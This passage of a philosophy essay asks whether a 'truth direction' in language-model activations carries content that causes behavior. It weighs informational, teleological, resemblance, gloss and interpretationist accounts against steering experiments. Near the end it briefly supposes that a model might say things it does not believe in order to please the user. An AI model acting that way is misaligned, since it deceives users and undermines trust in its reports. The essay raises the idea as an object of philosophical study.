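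Dretske's defenders can accept this, because his account was meant to explain why an internal state is connected to its effect. A smoke detector turns on the sprinklers today because smoke reached its sensor, but it is wired to them because an electrician wanted them to come on when there was smoke. If someone had connected the wire by accident, the sprinklers would come on in the same way, but the connection would have a different explanation. Similarly, what s indicated in training could explain why s leads to "TRUE" at all, although what it indicated then doesn't help to produce today's answer.

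This reply makes sense for thermostats but needs care with models, because gradient descent is also a calculation with numbers. The update uses s, t and p, and none of them is a truth value. Truth affects the weights only because people tend to write "TRUE" after true statements. That influence is still real, because if Chicago had been in Canada, people would have written different sentences and training would have produced different weights. Truth has no influence where the text doesn't reflect the facts, as with the kettles and toasters.

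Steering can't test Dretske's explanation, because it changes s, not w. In the small model, moving s from −1 to +1 raises the probability of "TRUE" from 10 to 90 percent. This shows how large w is, but not whether training made it that large because s matched the truth or because s matched popular belief. If every statement in the training text was either both true and widely believed or neither, even a complete record of the updates would give no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

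To separate them, researchers would have to change the training. They could freeze the layers that produce s and retrain the later ones from the same starting weights on different labels. In one version, "TRUE" would follow true statements, including surprising ones. In another, it would follow whatever most people believe. In a third, the labels would be shuffled so that s matched them only half the time. If a strong connection developed in some versions and not in others, the difference would be due to what s indicated about the labels, since s itself would be the same in all of them. Steering can't provide this comparison. The experiment would show what can give a state its effects, but finding out what did so in an existing model would also require evidence about the text it learned from.

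### Whether the states resemble what they represent

O'Brien agrees with Dretske about what needs explaining but thinks he chose the wrong relationship to explain it. Temperature bends the strip in a thermostat, and the strip's curves also correspond to temperatures in an orderly way. If the curves matched the temperatures by coincidence, the thermostat would still control the furnace properly. If temperature heated and cooled the strip without changing its shape, the thermostat would fail to control the furnace. O'Brien concludes that the correspondence explains how the thermostat controls the furnace, and that content can be causal if it depends on resemblance.

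The resemblance here is second-order, meaning that relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent. Suppose the strip bends by 6, 4 and 2 millimeters at 10, 15 and 20 degrees. Equal steps in temperature go with equal steps in bending, although a bend is nothing like a temperature. But the same three bends also mirror any three prices that rise in equal steps. O'Brien answers that what a system does determines what its states represent. The strip controls a furnace that heats the air, so its bends represent air temperature, not prices.

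A truth direction would need a pattern of this kind across many statements, and the logical relations between statements provide one. If "Lima is in Peru" has a positive projection, "Lima is not in Peru" should have a negative one. Joining statements with "and" is a more revealing test, because it can distinguish truth from being widely believed, plausible or often asserted. Joining two true statements always produces a true statement. But if 60 percent of people believe each of two statements, as few as 20 percent may believe both, so joining two widely believed statements can produce one that isn't widely believed. Two plausible statements can also be implausible together, and people rarely assert long strings of facts. A direction on which joined true statements still had positive projections would therefore match truth better than it matched these alternatives. This evidence would not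 be conclusive, since a consistent set of false beliefs has the same structure.

Resemblance probably does not make content causal in the way O'Brien hopes. Like indication, resemblance is a relation to something outside the system. The bend in a thermostat's strip closes the circuit, and it would do so even if the strip's bends no longer matched the temperature. O'Brien rightly says that a state which resembles something must have properties that a system can use, but then those properties produce the behavior, not the resemblance. If a sufficient physical cause rules out a causal role for relations to the outside world, it rules one out for resemblance too. If it does not, O'Brien loses this reason for preferring resemblance to indication. Resemblance can explain success, such as why the thermostat keeps the room comfortable.

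Williams accepts that resemblance might ground content if a system's success depends on that resemblance, but doubts that researchers have shown this for language models. In one study, the similarities among models' activations for color words such as "violet" and "turquoise" modestly matched the similarities among the colors. But people also use the words for similar colors in similar ways, so the activations might reflect how the words are used in text and match the colors only as a side effect.

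Williams holds that a resemblance matters only if the model's later processing responds to the relations among its states. There is some evidence that it does. Merullo and colleagues found that a vector involved in getting from "Poland" to "Warsaw" could also get a model from "China" to "Beijing", though in 37 percent of cases adding it had no effect. Williams also requires that the model's success depend on how well those relations match the relations among the things it supposedly represents. When Chen and colleagues pushed activations for cities away from their real coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the cities' countries. Pushing toward the real coordinates helped only a little.

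Williams points out that this study did not compare the map with alternatives, such as the pattern of which names occur together in text. A researcher could adjust the activations to fit each pattern in turn and see which adjustment improved the model's performance more. The same test would work for a truth direction. One set of adjustments would make the projections for myths and surprising facts match the truth, and another would make them match popular belief. The measure of success has to suit the model's training. A model that learned only to predict text succeeds when it gives probable answers, so "Warsaw" would still count as a success after the move to Kraków.

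### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks these attempts to find the one relation that gives a state its content are unnecessary. In her view, a computational theory describes the mathematical function a system computes, how the system computes it, and facts about the system's usual surroundings. Everyday contents such as "edge" or "fly" belong instead to a gloss, an informal commentary that connects the theory with what we wanted to understand.

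One of her examples is David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage smooths an image and finds where the brightness changes sharply. The theory defines this stage by its mathematics. The stage would compute the same function in a system for hearing, although nobody would then say that it represented light. In another example, the brain guides a hand to an object by subtracting the hand's position from the object's. A sailor who knew the positions of a ship and a treasure relative to the home port could use the same subtraction to find a course from the ship to the treasure.

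To show how the gloss can vary, Egan describes a visual mechanism called Visua and its physical duplicate on another planet. Light behaves differently there, so states that correlate with the edges of objects on Earth correlate with shadows on the other planet. Both mechanisms help their owners see, and they compute the same function in the same way. An editor who wants to sell one textbook on both planets asks for a description that fits both mechanisms, so the textbook's author writes that they represent "edgedows". The description is accurate, but readers on Earth dislike it because they wanted to know how people see edges.

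On this view, the mathematical theory of a truth direction would describe the vector, the weights that respond to it, and the fact that positive projections usually come from true statements. "It means *true*" would be a gloss, useful to researchers who want to detect lies. Researchers who study text prediction might say "it means *likely*" about the same direction. Either gloss would have to fit how the model uses the state, but where both fit, the researchers' purposes would decide between them. A model could misrepresent a statement relative to the task we had in mind even if its arithmetic was correct. Steering experiments would supply facts for the mathematical theory, but they could not show that the state acted because of its gloss.

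Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, uses a study of face recognition in macaques to defend the view that content explains something. Chang and Tsao described each face with 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. They found that some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but both kinds do the same calculation. Each cell multiplies the numbers by its own weights and adds the results, as a probe does. For example, if a face were described by one shape number and one appearance number, (3, 5), a shape cell with weights (1, 0) would give 3 and an appearance cell with weights (0, 1) would give 5.

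Heemskerk argues that since the function is the same, the scientists must be telling the cells apart by their content. One objection is that the cells' preferences also differ, and preferences are just numbers. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle explains why a cell has those numbers, and that we can't explain face recognition without mentioning what the cells respond to in faces.

That is a good reason to mention faces, but Egan can already do so, because her theory includes facts about what a system's states regularly vary with. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to call those facts content. Heemskerk also imagines that the shape cells come to represent sounds. The monkeys would then either stop recognizing faces or their brains would have to recognize them in a new way, so a change in content would make a difference to the system. But the cells' calculations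 change along with their content in this example, so we can't tell which change matters. Visua and its duplicate differ only in content, and they work in exactly the same way.

Heemskerk also makes a more helpful proposal, that we should assign a state only the content that the rest of the system can decode, because scientists can often extract information from a brain that the brain itself can't use. For a language model, that means the content that later layers can extract from an activation. Steering can test part of this, because it shows which differences in an activation those layers respond to. The standard is hard to meet even for the macaques. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the faces the animals saw from about 200 cells, but it is still a hypothesis that the brain decodes the cells in the same way.

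### Beliefs without meaningful inner causes

Interpretationists begin with behavior instead of inner states. Goldstein and Levinstein name Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson as leading examples. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior is complex enough and beliefs and desires best explain it. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to achieve the goals. We must therefore work out its beliefs and desires together. If a model sends a traveler without a passport to Houston instead of Chicago, we can explain that it wants to help her and believes Chicago is abroad, or that it knows where Chicago is and wants to annoy her.

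An interpretationist doesn't have to think a truth direction means anything by itself. Any meaning it has comes from its effects on the whole system. If adding the direction to a model's activations reliably changed the model from seeming to disbelieve a statement to seeming to believe it, in its choices as well as its answers, "truth direction" would be a reasonable name. A model that labeled "Chicago is in Canada" as true but still treated Chicago as an American city would not clearly believe the statement, wherever its activations lay along the direction.

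This makes interpretationism the easiest position to hold for someone who thinks that only the numbers produce the output. Beliefs can be real and explain behavior even though no inner state acts through its meaning, but the explanation no longer identifies an inner cause. People like Fodor, who wanted beliefs to be inner states that act in line with their contents, will think this gives up what they were trying to defend. The explanation may also be circular if the belief that Chicago is abroad is nothing more than a tendency to act in ways such as sending the traveler to Houston. The interpretationist's best answer is the one Pettit gave for functional states, that the same belief also predicts other behavior.

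Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models meet the interpretationist's standard. In favor, they cite experiments in which models changed their offers in bargaining games after playing the other role, and more recent agents that write and test software over many steps. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it. However, users set the agents' goals, and small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

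They offer two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. The second reply needs independent evidence, because we could defend almost any claim about what a model believes by saying it was lying. The first reply fits steering better, since steering lasts only as long as the researcher applies it, and we can ask what the steered model believes during that conversation.

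Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident about representation than about belief. Their case that models represent something is reasonable, but it leaves open which of the four meanings a truth direction has, and the accounts differ in how far steering could help to decide:

| Account | What settles the direction's meaning | Could this meaning explain behavior? | What steering can show |
|---|---|---|---|
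| Informational | What the state is normally a sign of, which may be several things at once | It may explain why answers are usually right, but not what produces a particular answer | Whether the model uses the state, but not which correlated property it represents |
| Function and learning | What the state indicated when training gave it its effects | It explains why the state has its effects, but not what triggers an answer now | How strong the effects are; only changes to training can show why |
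| Structural resemblance | Which relations the states mirror, together with what the system does | It explains success, if success depends on the match | Whether a closer match with truth helps more than a closer match with a rival |
| Egan's gloss | Researchers' purposes, among descriptions that fit how the model uses the state | No, the mathematics and facts about the surroundings explain it | Facts for the mathematical theory, but not which gloss is correct |
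| Interpretationism | Which beliefs and desires best explain the behavior of the whole system | Yes, without any inner state acting through its meaning | Whether a push changes answers and choices as a new belief would |
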